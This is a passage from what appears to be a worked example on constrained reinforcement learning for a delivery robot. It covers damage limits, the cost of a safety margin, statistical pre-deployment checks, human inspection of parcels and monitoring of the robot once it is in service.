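If the courier decides independently at each step, its damage exceeds 2 on 4.5% of days. The daily limit is therefore slack, its multiplier is zero, and the designer does not need to add the day's damage to the state. Without the safety margin, at 25%, damage would exceed 2 on 5.1% of days, just over the limit. The margin reduces the return by only 0.035 per step.

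Before deployment, the designer should run the following checks:

1. Run the final policy for 10,000 steps and measure its damage. If its real average is 0.24, the measured average will exceed 0.25 only about 1% of the time. If the real average is 0.25, this will happen about half the time.
2. Count the days with more than 2 units of damage. The margin here is narrow, so the same 1% rate of false alarms requires about 11,000 simulated days. A much higher count at the same average damage would mean that the courier concentrates its fast driving on certain days.
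3. Have people inspect the parcels from 300 randomly chosen steps on which the sensor reported no damage. If they find none, hidden damage probably affects less than 1% of such steps (with 95% confidence). At one unit each, that would add less than 0.008 to the average, which the margin covers.
4. Try to make the control program let the robot through a red light, since the training objective does nothing to prevent this.
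5. Show the owner the price of the damage limit. Loosening it by 0.01 would raise the return by 0.035, of which the extra KL penalty would offset about 0.01. If damage costs the firm more than 3.5 per unit, the owner may want a stricter limit than the contract requires.

The measurements also have to continue once the robot is in service. If new parcels are more fragile and fast driving causes 1.1 units of damage instead of 1, average damage rises to 0.264, which breaks the contract even though the robot drives exactly as it did in the tests.
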